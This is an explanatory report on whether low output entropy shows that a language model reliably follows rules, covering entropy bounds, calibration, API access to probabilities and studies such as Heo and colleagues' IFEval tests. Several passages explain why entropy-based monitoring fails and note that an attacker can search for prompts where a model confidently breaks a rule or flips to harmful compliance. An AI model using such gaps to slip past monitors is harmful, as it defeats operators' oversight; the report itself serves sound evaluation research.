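# Does low output entropy signal robust rule adherence in language models?

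## What do output entropy and rule adherence mean?

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. A large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) writes by computing a distribution over possible next pieces of text, drawing one, and repeating. When nearly all the probability falls on one continuation, the output entropy is low and the model looks certain. Rule adherence means following rules such as a user's request for fewer than fifty words, a company's restriction of its assistant to questions about its own products, or developers' training to refuse certain requests. The question is whether low entropy shows that a model follows its rules and will keep following them when prompts change or turn hostile.

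A model can have low output entropy and still give the wrong answer. Entropy is nonetheless an appealing measure of reliability, because an assistant that always gives the same answer seems dependable and because measuring entropy takes little extra computation, since the model already computes the probabilities in order to write. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) encourages developers to use token probabilities to build more reliable applications. It suggests accepting a classification only if its probability exceeds, say, 90%, and sending it to a human if the top two candidates are close. In Dong's example, the model must label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" receives a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of about 0.98, which passes the threshold, but the label may still be wrong because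 the sentence could also be read as a complaint.

### From prompt to probabilities

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The chosen token then joins the input and the computation starts again, until the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, set out. With z(v) for the logit of token v and T for a setting called temperature, the probability of v is

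p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

At temperature T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution and higher ones flatten it, and as T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Temperature raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, a ratio of 9 to 1. At T = 0.5 the ratio becomes 81 to 1, which gives probabilities of 0.988 and 0.012. At T = 2 it becomes 3 to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25.

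Operators can also cut off the tail of the distribution, for instance by keeping only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p). In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) list these methods and lower temperature among the standard techniques that improve text quality but reduce diversity. All of these methods reduce entropy without changing the model's weights, so an entropy figure is hard to interpret without the sampling settings that produced it.

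### Measures of spread and confidence

Token entropy is the spread of the distribution over the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. For 0.5 and 0.5, it is exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. The temperature change above lowers the 0.469 bits to 0.095 at T = 0.5 and raises it to 0.811 at T = 2.

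Entropy depends on the whole distribution, including the tokens the model did not choose. If the top token keeps its 0.9 but the remaining 0.1 spreads evenly over a thousand others, entropy rises from 0.469 to about 1.47 bits. In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish uncertainty, which describes the distribution, from confidence, which describes one particular output, and note that high confidence in one output need not mean low uncertainty overall.

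For a whole output y of N tokens, the sequence probability P(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt x and the tokens before it. It shrinks quickly with length. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a sequence probability of only 0.13. Perplexity removes the effect of length:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token))

The same 200-token answer has a perplexity of 1.01, close to the minimum of 1. A text whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity can be computed for any text, including text written by a person, such as a prompt.

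Output entropy is the spread over whole outputs to one prompt:

H(Y | x) = −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), where the sum runs over all possible outputs y.

The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, so nobody computes this sum directly. The usual estimate draws M outputs and averages −log P(y | x) over them. Papers use terms inconsistently here. Xia and colleagues call this estimate predictive entropy, but Huang and colleagues use that name for −log P of a single output, which measures how improbable that output was, not how spread out the possible outputs are. Xia and colleagues also use "perplexity" for the average negative log-probability, without taking the exponential. This doesn't change how texts rank, but it means their numbers can't be compared with other people's.

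Much of the variation among whole outputs is in wording. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with one of three differently worded refusals, each with probability 0.3, or with actual instructions, with probability 0.1. The output entropy is 1.90 bits. Semantic entropy groups outputs that mean the same thing and applies the entropy formula to the groups. Here the groups have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is again 0.469 bits. To form the groups, a language model or a smaller classifier compares sampled outputs in pairs and puts two together if each implies the other. Without token probabilities, one can estimate each group's probability from its share of the samples, a version Xia and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy. Grouping by meaning suits refusals better than formatting, because two answers with the same content fall into one group even if only one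 is in capitals and the rule forbids capitals.

Two further measures come from asking the model about its own answer. Stated confidence is the certainty the model reports in words or numbers, either along with the answer or in a second round of questioning. P(true), which Xia and colleagues trace to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), is the probability the model assigns to the token "true" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is true or false. Unlike stated confidence, P(true) requires access to token probabilities.

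### Three kinds of rule, three claims about them

Here, a rule is any constraint that users, operators or developers want a model to obey. An output adheres to a rule if it satisfies the constraint, and violates the rule otherwise.

A short program can check whether a model's output follows some instructions, such as a word limit, a ban on commas, or a requirement to reply in valid JSON (a structured data format). Benchmarks such as IFEval consist of instructions like these. Sometimes the interface enforces the format itself, in which case a correct format is no evidence that the model follows the rule. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* warns that one of the company's interfaces ignores a setting for strict data formats, so the output may not match the format, and refers developers who need a guarantee to another interface.

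System-prompt constraints are standing instructions that an application's operator places before the conversation, such as "discuss only our products" or "never reveal the discount code." Judging adherence to them often takes a human reader or a second model, and rules from different sources can conflict. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that unclear or conflicting guidance in an instruction file may cause GPT-6 Astra to pause its work early, and advises developers to specify which instructions take priority. If rules conflict and no one has specified their priority, there may be no fact about which output counts as adherence.

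Refusal policies are the third kind. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and answering one of them is called harmful compliance, which counts as a violation. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to cause harmful compliance. A model may refuse some requests in one sample and answer them in the next. Some refusals don't come from the model. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, separate safety classifiers screen requests to Claude Fable 5.1, and a request they decline returns a refusal code with a category. Such a refusal need not be related to the model's own token probabilities.

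When people say that a model "follows" a rule, they may mean that the output in front of them satisfies it, that every output the model could produce for this prompt would satisfy it, or that the model would also satisfy it on other prompts, such as reworded, longer, or hostile ones. Let a(x) be the adherence rate at prompt x, which is the total probability of all outputs that satisfy the rule. One good output shows only that a(x) is above zero. If a(x) = 0.9, a single sample will probably satisfy the rule, but the chance that ten independent samples all do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The second meaning requires a(x) to equal 1, or in practice to be very close to 1. The third concerns a(x′) for every prompt x′ in some wider set, and no formula for entropy at x contains a term for x′. In this report, robust adherence means high adherence rates on repeated samples and across changed and hostile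 prompts.

### Calibration and ranking

Researchers test whether a confidence score predicts adherence in two ways, which can give opposite results. One is calibration, the agreement between the score and the observed rate of adherence. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort outputs into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the observed rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. For example, if five outputs have a confidence of 0.9 and four of them adhere, the gap is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If five others have a confidence of 0.6 and two of them adhere, the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The two bins are the same size, so the ECE is 0.15.

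AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen adhering output scores higher than a randomly chosen violation, with ties counting half. Six adhering outputs and four violations make 24 pairs. The adhering output scores higher in 12 pairs, the violation scores higher in two, and the other ten are ties. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

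Now relabel the scores, 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.4. The ECE drops to zero, and the AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order has not changed. Or give all ten outputs a score of 0.6. Six of ten do adhere, so this too is perfect calibration, yet the score cannot tell a single violation from a good output and its AUROC is 0.5. (Cao and colleagues use "entropy calibration" for something else, a match between a model's entropy over its own text and its average loss on human text. A model can have that property and break every rule.)

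The measures are not interchangeable in practice. Xia and colleagues tested twelve of them on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. They generated one answer at temperature 0.1 and, for methods that need several, twenty at temperature 1. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, perplexity did no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, while P(true) did much better. On German-to-English translation, the AUROC was 0.69 for P(true), 0.64 for semantic entropy, 0.53 for stated confidence and 0.48 for perplexity. Stated confidence ranked first on one set of questions about common misconceptions but near the bottom on a set of trivia questions. These results concern whether answers were correct, so they are at best indirect evidence about rule adherence, but they are reason enough to check which measure was used in any result about "confidence".

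### What commercial interfaces return

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every token probability, but customers of the leading companies mostly cannot. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities unless a GPT-6 model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI's documentation on reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also reject "none", so the same restriction presumably covers them. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities, and Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any temperature below 1.

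Google has also restricted access to log-probabilities since Dong's guide, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, and a reply confirmed that this was intentional for the 3.X models. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash also ignores the temperature setting. Companies that do return probabilities may return them for only the top 20 tokens at each step. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) found this limit at OpenAI and DeepSeek, and concludes that entropy figures from such data are probably slightly too low.

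Hidden reasoning also makes output entropy harder to measure. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns that text, but OpenAI keeps it hidden, and Anthropic's native interface can return a summary. Token probabilities for the final answer describe the model only after this reasoning, which may have already settled what the answer will be. If a model's reasoning ends half the time in "refuse" and half the time in "answer", and the visible reply then follows with certainty, every visible token has an entropy of zero on every run, but the output entropy, counted over refusing and answering, is 1 bit.

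The remaining option is to estimate uncertainty from a model's responses alone. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 such methods, including stated confidence and repeated sampling, on four models and four dataset settings. No method was best in every case. In *Pinocchio* (2026), Hayes, Pal and colleagues trained a separate model to judge responses from seven language models without access to their probabilities. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on held-out responses, though it was again predicting correctness. The direct way to estimate entropy itself is to send the same prompt many times, group the replies and count how many fall into each group. For agents, which take many steps per task, this requires many model calls. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) puts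 the total at the number of samples times the number of steps, and concludes that this is rarely acceptable in interactive use. The estimate can also be too low, because twenty replies that all fall into one group give exactly zero, whatever probability the model gave to replies that were not sampled.

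## What can low entropy prove about adherence?

Low output entropy on a prompt limits how often a model can switch between obeying a rule and breaking it. This limit follows from the definition of entropy, so it holds for every model and every rule that can be checked from the prompt and output. It is the only guarantee about adherence that entropy alone gives, and it applies to one prompt at a time.

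### The bound on the violation rate

Let A be 1 if the output Y satisfies the rule and 0 if it violates it. Anyone who knows the prompt and the output can work out A, so A cannot be more uncertain than Y. To see this in the formula, split the possible outputs to prompt x into those that adhere and those that violate. With v for the violation rate, which is 1 − a(x), the entropy splits too:

H(Y | x) = h(v) + (1 − v) · H(Y | x, adheres) + v · H(Y | x, violates)

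Here h(v) = −v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v) is the entropy of A. The other two terms measure the variety among adhering outputs and the variety among violations. Neither can be negative, so h(v) ≤ H(Y | x).

h(v) is zero when the violation rate v is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 1 bit when v is 0.5. A low upper bound on h(v) therefore shows that v is near 0 or near 1, but not which.

| Output entropy on the prompt | Possible violation rates |
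|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | below 0.09% or above 99.91% |
| 0.1 bits | below 1.3% or above 98.7% |
| 0.25 bits | below 4.2% or above 95.8% |
| 0.5 bits | below 11% or above 89% |
| 1 bit or more | any |

Outputs of ordinary length rarely have entropies this low. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) estimated whole-output entropy for the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models on four kinds of task. They drew 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task. The lowest of their 24 averages was 16.2 nats, or about 23 bits, for the tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B on coding. That equals the entropy of a uniform choice among about eleven million programs, which is too high for the bound to exclude anything.

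Grouping outputs lowers the entropy, and the bound still applies if the outputs in each group either all follow the rule or all break it. Groups based on meaning usually meet this condition for refusals but not for many formatting rules. For example, a model that writes the same sentence in forbidden capitals half the time has a semantic entropy of zero and a violation rate of 50%. Sorting outputs into "adheres" and "violates" would meet the condition, but it requires checking each output against the rule, which already gives an estimate of the violation rate and makes the entropy unnecessary.

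### Consistently right or consistently wrong

A model that adheres 99% of the time and one that adheres 1% of the time have the same entropy of adherence, 0.08 bits. Suppose a system prompt requires replies in French, but the model nearly always answers English questions in English. Its choice of language has low entropy, yet nearly every reply breaks the rule. A model that nearly always replies in French can have the same entropy, because the entropy formula has no term for the rule.

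Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same complaint about uncertainty measures in general. They argue that semantic entropy, P(true) and related methods amount to clustering, because they measure how closely a model's answers agree with one another without checking them against the truth. They compare these methods to the silhouette coefficient, which is high when data points form tight clusters, whether or not the clusters are meaningful. They exempt token entropy and perplexity from the clustering argument, but the symmetry of h applies to those as well.

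But their conclusion that current methods are "fundamentally blind" to factual reality is too strong if the model is known to do well on average. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that for questions with a single right answer, low entropy implies a small error with high probability, provided that the model does well on average. Low entropy means that one answer has most of the probability. If that answer is right, the loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) is small, and if it is wrong, the loss is large. A model with a low average loss therefore cannot give wrong answers with low entropy on many prompts.

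The argument carries over to rules, with "adheres" as the single right answer and −ln a(x) as the loss. Take prompts on which the entropy of adherence is at most 0.1 bits. Wherever the model is on the wrong side, a(x) is below 0.013 and the loss is at least 4.34 nats. Let L be the average loss over all prompts and q the share of prompts with such low entropy. Then the share of low-entropy prompts on the adhering side is at least

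1 − L / (4.34 · q)

If q is 80% and L is 0.1 nats (a typical adherence rate of about 90%), at least 97% of the low-entropy prompts are on the adhering side. The guaranteed share drops to 71% if L is 1 nat, and there is no guarantee at 3.5 nats.

Estimating L requires checking many outputs against the rule, and those checks, not entropy, show whether the model tends to follow the rule or break it. The result also applies to prompts drawn at random from the population used to estimate L. Someone trying to cause a violation can instead search for the 3% of prompts on which the model breaks the rule with low entropy.

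### High entropy without violations

The converse of the bound fails because high entropy is not a sign of violations. Suppose a user asks for a story of under fifty words, and the model is equally likely to write any of 1,024 stories, all short enough. The output entropy is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and the violation rate is zero. If 512 of the stories are too long, the violation rate rises to 50%, but the entropy is still 10 bits. Of these, 1 bit is for whether the story adheres and 9 bits are for which story it is.

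A model can obey most rules in many ways, so Tomov and colleagues' result for single-answer questions doesn't help if we compute entropy over the answers themselves. They show that when several answers are valid, no function of the model's output probabilities can distinguish a model that has matched the true distribution of answers from one that is badly wrong.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models' answers to 539 matched sets of questions. One version of each question had a single right answer, another accepted any of several, and a third was too vague to answer without asking for clarification. The paper scored each measure by how well it ranked good answers above bad ones, where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. When questions had several valid answers instead of one, the score fell from 0.593 to 0.405 for average token entropy, from 0.589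 to 0.429 for semantic entropy, and from 0.611 to 0.262 for stated confidence. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, but its score still fell because the valid answers differed in meaning.

For the vague questions, by contrast, uncertainty scores were too low, so a model could look sure of an answer when it should have asked what the user meant. These tests covered question answering, but an instruction such as "name one suitable hotel" also lets a model choose among several valid answers, and an unclear instruction can mislead it just as a vague question can.

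### What averages hide

Since whole-output entropy grows with length, people often report the average per token instead. If 199 tokens of a 200-token answer each have an entropy of 0.02 bits and the other has 1 bit, the average is (199 × 0.02 + 1)/200, or about 0.025 bits, which looks like near-certainty. But if that one uncertain token determines whether the model refuses a dangerous request or answers it, the violation rate is 50%.

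The bound still holds here because it applies to total entropy, not the per-token average. Cheng and colleagues prove that token entropies, summed along each output and averaged over outputs, equal the entropy of the whole output (including its length). In the example, the total is about 5 bits, which is too high for the bound to exclude anything. A 200-token answer would have to average less than 0.0005 bits per token for its total to be under 0.1 bits. In the Gemma coding result, per-token perplexity was only 1.04, but the total was 23 bits.

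Uneven entropy of this kind is normal, at least in mathematical reasoning. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes token entropies in two large sets of worked solutions as heavily skewed, with most tokens very predictable and a few uncertain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the uncertain ones "forking tokens" because they often lead the reasoning down different paths.

Replacing the average with the entropy of the most uncertain tokens is also a problem, because those tokens are often unimportant. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens that express planning have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens relate to planning. Most of the other high-entropy tokens vary only in phrasing.

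Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, explain how this happens. They divide the vocabulary into content tokens and tokens used for connectives or formatting, then split token entropy the way the formula above splits output entropy. In an example they construct, the model is unsure at one position whether to write a connective such as "wait", and which one, but the content to follow is almost settled, with an entropy of 0.08 nats. At another position the content itself is open, with an entropy of 1.34 nats. Raw entropy is still higher at the first position. In models trained heavily on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, connectives and formatting accounted for 26 to 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. Leaving them out isn't safe either, because a "wait" can change what comes next. In one reasoning model, the choice of connective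 carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it.

A decisive token can also have low entropy. If it leads to a violation 1% of the time, its entropy is about 0.08 bits, and no search for uncertain tokens would find it. Over a million requests, it would lead to about ten thousand violations.

### Certainty after the reasoning is over

For a model that reasons before it answers, the entropy of the answer depends on whether one measures it before or after the reasoning. Let R be the reasoning trace and Y the final answer. Then

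H(Y) = H(Y | R) + I(Y; R)

The first term is the average entropy of the answer once the trace is fixed. The second, the mutual information, is how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer. If the reasoning leads to certain refusal half the time and certain harmful compliance the other half, each with one fixed wording, the outcome is settled before the visible answer starts. H(Y | R) is then zero, and I(Y; R) accounts for the whole 1 bit of output entropy.

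Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for this pattern in four open reasoning models. They gave each model 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts and generated five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. One of the four, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, scored every answer, including its own, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full harmful compliance. The researchers then compared the spread of scores for each prompt with the spread that remained once the trace was fixed. Fixing the trace reduced the average standard deviation from 0.212 to 0.108 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 0.045 to 0.003 for GPT-OSS-20B.

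Some prompts came very close to a coin toss. Asked to teach someone identity theft and the use of stolen credit cards, the DeepSeek model produced three reasoning traces that led to refusal in all ten continuations and two that led to full harmful compliance in all ten. If these observed frequencies are treated as probabilities, the outcome has an entropy of 0.97 bits before the reasoning and zero after it. Such prompts were far from typical. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked them because they varied so much, and GPT-OSS-20B's low figures partly reflect how often it refused regardless of the trace. But an operator can't tell from the final answer's probabilities whether a prompt is of this kind. Finding out requires running the model repeatedly from the prompt, with new reasoning each time.

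### From one prompt to another

Even a correct guarantee on one prompt doesn't extend to the next. A model could refuse a request 99% of the time in one wording and answer it 99% of the time in another, with the same low entropy both times. To see what would have to be true for adherence to carry over, it helps to write the adherence rate as log-odds:

m(x) = ln( a(x) / (1 − a(x)) )

This is the model's margin on prompt x. It is zero at 50% adherence, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and it is negative when violations are more common than adherence. If changing the prompt from x to x′ lowers the log-odds by s, the new adherence rate is

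a(x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − m(x)))

The size of s is the model's sensitivity to that change. If a model adheres 99% of the time and the change lowers its log-odds of adherence by 5, from 4.6 to −0.4, its adherence drops to about 40%. Another model that starts at 90% and whose log-odds fall by only 1, to 1.2, still adheres about 77% of the time. The first model's adherence has lower entropy on the original prompt (0.08 bits versus 0.47), so anyone choosing the model with lower entropy would pick the one that does worse on the changed prompt.

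Robust adherence depends on both the margin, meaning the log-odds that the model follows the rule, and how sensitive that margin is to change. Entropy reflects only the size of the margin, so margins of 4.6 (99% adherence) and −4.6 (1% adherence) give the same entropy. A margin large enough to absorb a big shift is also hard to detect by sampling. To stay at 95% adherence after its margin drops by 5, a model needs a starting margin of 7.9, or about one violation in 2,800 outputs. Twenty samples usually wouldn't distinguish it from a model at 99%, because neither would usually produce a violation.

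Lowering the temperature can reduce entropy on the original prompt while making adherence worse on a changed one. Suppose a single token decides between refusing and answering, and only these two options have any real probability. The margin is then the difference between their logits divided by the temperature T, so halving T doubles both the margin and the shift. The model that went from 99% to 40% at T = 1 goes from 99.99% to about 31% at T = 0.5, although its entropy on the original prompt is now almost zero.

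*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) derives an upper limit on how far log-probabilities can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. It uses the approximation that a small change in a model's internal activations shifts a log-probability by roughly that change multiplied by the slope of the log-probability with respect to the activations. The limit was high because the models did not map prompts with the same meaning to similar activations. The template around a question also affected the logits more than the question did. A high limit doesn't prove that large shifts happen, though it did correlate with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Entropy doesn't measure the slopes or the distances between activations that determine this limit.

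Low entropy could still be a useful guide if sensitivity were about the same for every prompt. The prompts with the largest positive margins would then also be the most robust, though someone would first have to check which side the model was on. Measuring adherence on reworded and hostile prompts would test this argument. It is weakest for hostile prompts, because an attacker looks for the change with the largest s, which may be much larger than the average shift across harmless rewordings.

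### When low entropy would be good evidence

The entropy figure has to cover whole outputs, or groups that each contain only adherent outputs or only violations, and come from the sampling settings the application will use. If the model reasons before answering, each sample needs a fresh reasoning trace. The figure must also be well below 1 bit, or the bound rules out little or nothing.

Separate evidence must also show that the model is on the adhering side. Checking outputs provides this evidence directly, and calibration could provide it too. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied when to expect calibration. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, base models, which have learned only to predict text, were nearly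 always well calibrated when they answered directly. The theory allows outputs to be sorted into any classes, including "adheres" and "violates", but the experiments covered only question answering. If calibration held for a rule, then among prompts where a model put 98.7% of its probability on one side, that side would be the adhering one about 98.7% of the time.

Current assistants are poor candidates for this. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models trained further as assistants were often overconfident. In one family of models, supervised fine-tuning on example responses left calibration mostly intact, but then training the model to prefer one response over another damaged it. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics, even in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only when a model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it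 starts writing, and a model that works out its answer along the way often can't.

Finally, the prompts in use must stay close to the ones tested, or the model's sensitivity to the differences must be small compared with its margin. A company that uses a model to sort invoices can keep the instructions and template fixed, check a few thousand labels by hand, and then treat low entropy on a new invoice as fair evidence that the label follows the rules. The operator of a public chatbot doesn't have the same control, because users write the prompts and some try to make the model break the rules.

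## Do entropy and perplexity predict whether an instruction was followed?

In the most direct test to date, neither entropy nor perplexity predicted better than guessing whether a model had followed an instruction. *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gave four models instructions that a program can check, then tested whether various measures of uncertainty could distinguish replies that followed the instructions from those that broke them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have repeated only parts of the test on newer ones.

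The mathematical bound on violations applies to the entropy of whole outputs, but Heo and colleagues averaged token entropy along a single reply, so the bound doesn't settle whether their measure predicts rule-following. That average could still be a useful warning sign if models were usually less certain while breaking a rule than while following one.

### Rules that a program can check

The instructions came from IFEval, a benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Each of its 541 prompts combines a task, such as writing a letter or blog post, with one or more instructions about the form of the reply. The 25 types of instruction include word limits, required and forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, replies entirely in capitals and a fixed closing phrase.

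The programs that check the replies can make mistakes. If an instruction asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts part of that phrase in bold, the formatting characters break an exact match, although most readers would say the model followed the instruction. IFEval therefore has a strict score, which checks the reply as written, and a loose score, which also accepts a reply that passes after such formatting is removed.

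IFEval also checks only the form of a reply, so a model asked for a poem about whales in under fifty words could pass by answering "No".

### Entropy and perplexity scores on IFEval

Heo and colleagues tested four small open models: Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3-mini. They computed the perplexity, sequence probability and mean token entropy of each reply, and questioned the model to get P(true) and a stated confidence. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict from a model's internal activations whether a reply follows its instruction.

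On IFEval, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.50 for mean token entropy and between 0.43 and 0.48 for perplexity, depending on the model. An AUROC of 0.44 means that a reply that followed the instruction had lower entropy than one that broke it in only 44% of pairs. If half of the 541 replies were violations, a measure unrelated to adherence would score between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests. The higher scores are therefore within the range expected by chance, and the lowest are weak evidence that the more certain replies were more often violations.

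It isn't clear what the entropy scores measure. The formula printed in the paper, −p log p, uses only the probability p of the token that the model wrote and doesn't sum over the rest of the vocabulary. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), which uses token probabilities to monitor models, gives the standard formula, which includes the sum, but computes it over only the 20 most likely tokens. Without the sum, a token with probability 0.9 contributes 0.137 bits and a token with probability 0.01 only 0.066, so a very surprising token counts as more certain than an expected one. The printed formula may be a mistake. If the experiments used it as printed, the entropy scores are a poor measure of entropy, but the perplexity scores don't depend on it and are no better at predicting whether an instruction was followed.

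### Why a violation can be the more predictable text

Perplexity measures how expected a text is, and following a rule often requires unexpected text. For example, IFEval includes an instruction to use no commas, but a comma almost always follows "However" at the start of an English sentence. A model that is no longer following the rule writes that comma with very low token entropy, whereas following the rule may require a less usual continuation.

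Suppose a model is told not to use commas. A reply that uses them has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, so its perplexity is 1.11. A second reply avoids commas by using a token with probability 0.3 in ten places and is otherwise the same, so its perplexity is 1.24. Choosing the reply with lower perplexity would select the one that breaks the rule.

If the instruction makes the model give commas a low probability throughout, text without commas is as predictable as any other. Avoiding commas should make text less predictable mostly where the instruction has only weakly changed the model's probabilities, which is also where violations are most likely. This would explain scores slightly below 0.5, but Heo and colleagues did not test it. Averaging over the whole reply also dilutes any signal from the few tokens that decide whether the reply breaks the rule.

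### Separating the rule from everything else

Heo and colleagues suspected that IFEval was also an unfair test, because replies that follow an instruction and replies that break it can differ in other ways that affect uncertainty. They identified three such confounds.

Reply length is one confounder. If replies that break instructions are usually longer, sequence probability will seem to detect violations when it is only detecting length. Perplexity avoids this direct effect, but long and short replies may still differ in other ways, such as how repetitive they are.

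A model's uncertainty can also reflect the quality of its work. A model may be unsure because it knows little about the subject of an essay, yet easily keep to the word limit. IFEval counts that reply as a success, so the uncertainty measure scores worse, even though the model's doubt about the subject was justified.

The third confound is error severity. A reply that leaves out one of three required keywords and a reply that ignores the instruction altogether both count as violations. If one model mostly makes small errors and another makes large ones, their scores aren't comparable, because large errors are easier to spot.

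To remove these differences, Heo and colleagues built new test sets. For the two controlled sets, GPT-4 wrote both the replies that followed each instruction and the ones that broke it. The violations are obvious in Controlled-Easy and subtle in Controlled-Hard. A third set, Realistic, uses the tested models' own replies, screened for the quality of the work, so it is closer to ordinary use but less controlled.

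On Controlled-Easy, stated confidence did better than perplexity and entropy, and the probes reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79. The probes also gave the more reliable signal on Realistic. On Controlled-Hard every method did poorly, and the probes fell below 0.60. Removing IFEval's confounds therefore did not reveal a strong relationship between entropy and adherence. Other signals did improve the scores when the errors were easy to see.

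In the controlled sets, however, a Llama model processes text written by GPT-4. Its perplexity measures how expected another model's words are, and its activations may reflect a violation already in the text. Only IFEval and Realistic test a model's certainty while it writes its own reply. For an operator who wants to know whether to trust a reply, the near-chance scores for entropy and perplexity on IFEval are therefore more relevant.

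### Commas and recognised failures

The punctuation instruction seemed to be an exception. Models often broke it, yet on Controlled-Easy their stated confidence distinguished replies that followed it from those that didn't fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.73. Heo and colleagues suggest that the models recognise their failure even though they don't avoid it. If so, a model could write commas with low token entropy and then give its reply a low rating when asked.

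The evidence for this is thin. The scores for punctuation were barely higher than those for other types of instruction. Probes on the middle layers of the models, where one might expect to find such recognition, scored only 0.48 to 0.67. The replies in Controlled-Easy were GPT-4's, so at most the models recognised commas in someone else's text. The question they answered was also about "overall performance" and did not mention the instruction. (Heo and colleagues describe the rule as a ban on punctuation in general, but IFEval's version forbids only commas, which is a much easier rule to obey in readable prose.)

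Writing a reply and judging it probably draw on different abilities. A model may be able to spot a comma in finished text without having given the comma a low probability while writing. This is a reason to have a model check its replies in a second step, but it doesn't support using the entropy of the first step to predict whether it followed an instruction.

### Grouping replies by meaning or by verdict

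Semantic entropy is a poor measure for instructions like IFEval's because it groups replies by meaning, which can put replies that obey a formatting rule together with replies that break it. When replies are long and open-ended, it can also separate replies that all obey the rule. If a prompt asks for a blog post of at least 300 words, ten replies will probably form ten groups, with a semantic entropy of 3.3 bits, whether all or none of them are long enough.

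Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, grouped replies by whether they followed the rule. They wrote 30 prompts with constraints such as listing three colours as a JSON array or describing the weather without digits, and drew five replies to each from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A program labelled each reply "satisfied" or "violated", and they used the entropy of those verdicts to measure uncertainty. With five replies, the entropy can only be zero (all verdicts agree), 0.72 bits (a four-to-one split) or 0.97 bits (three to two).

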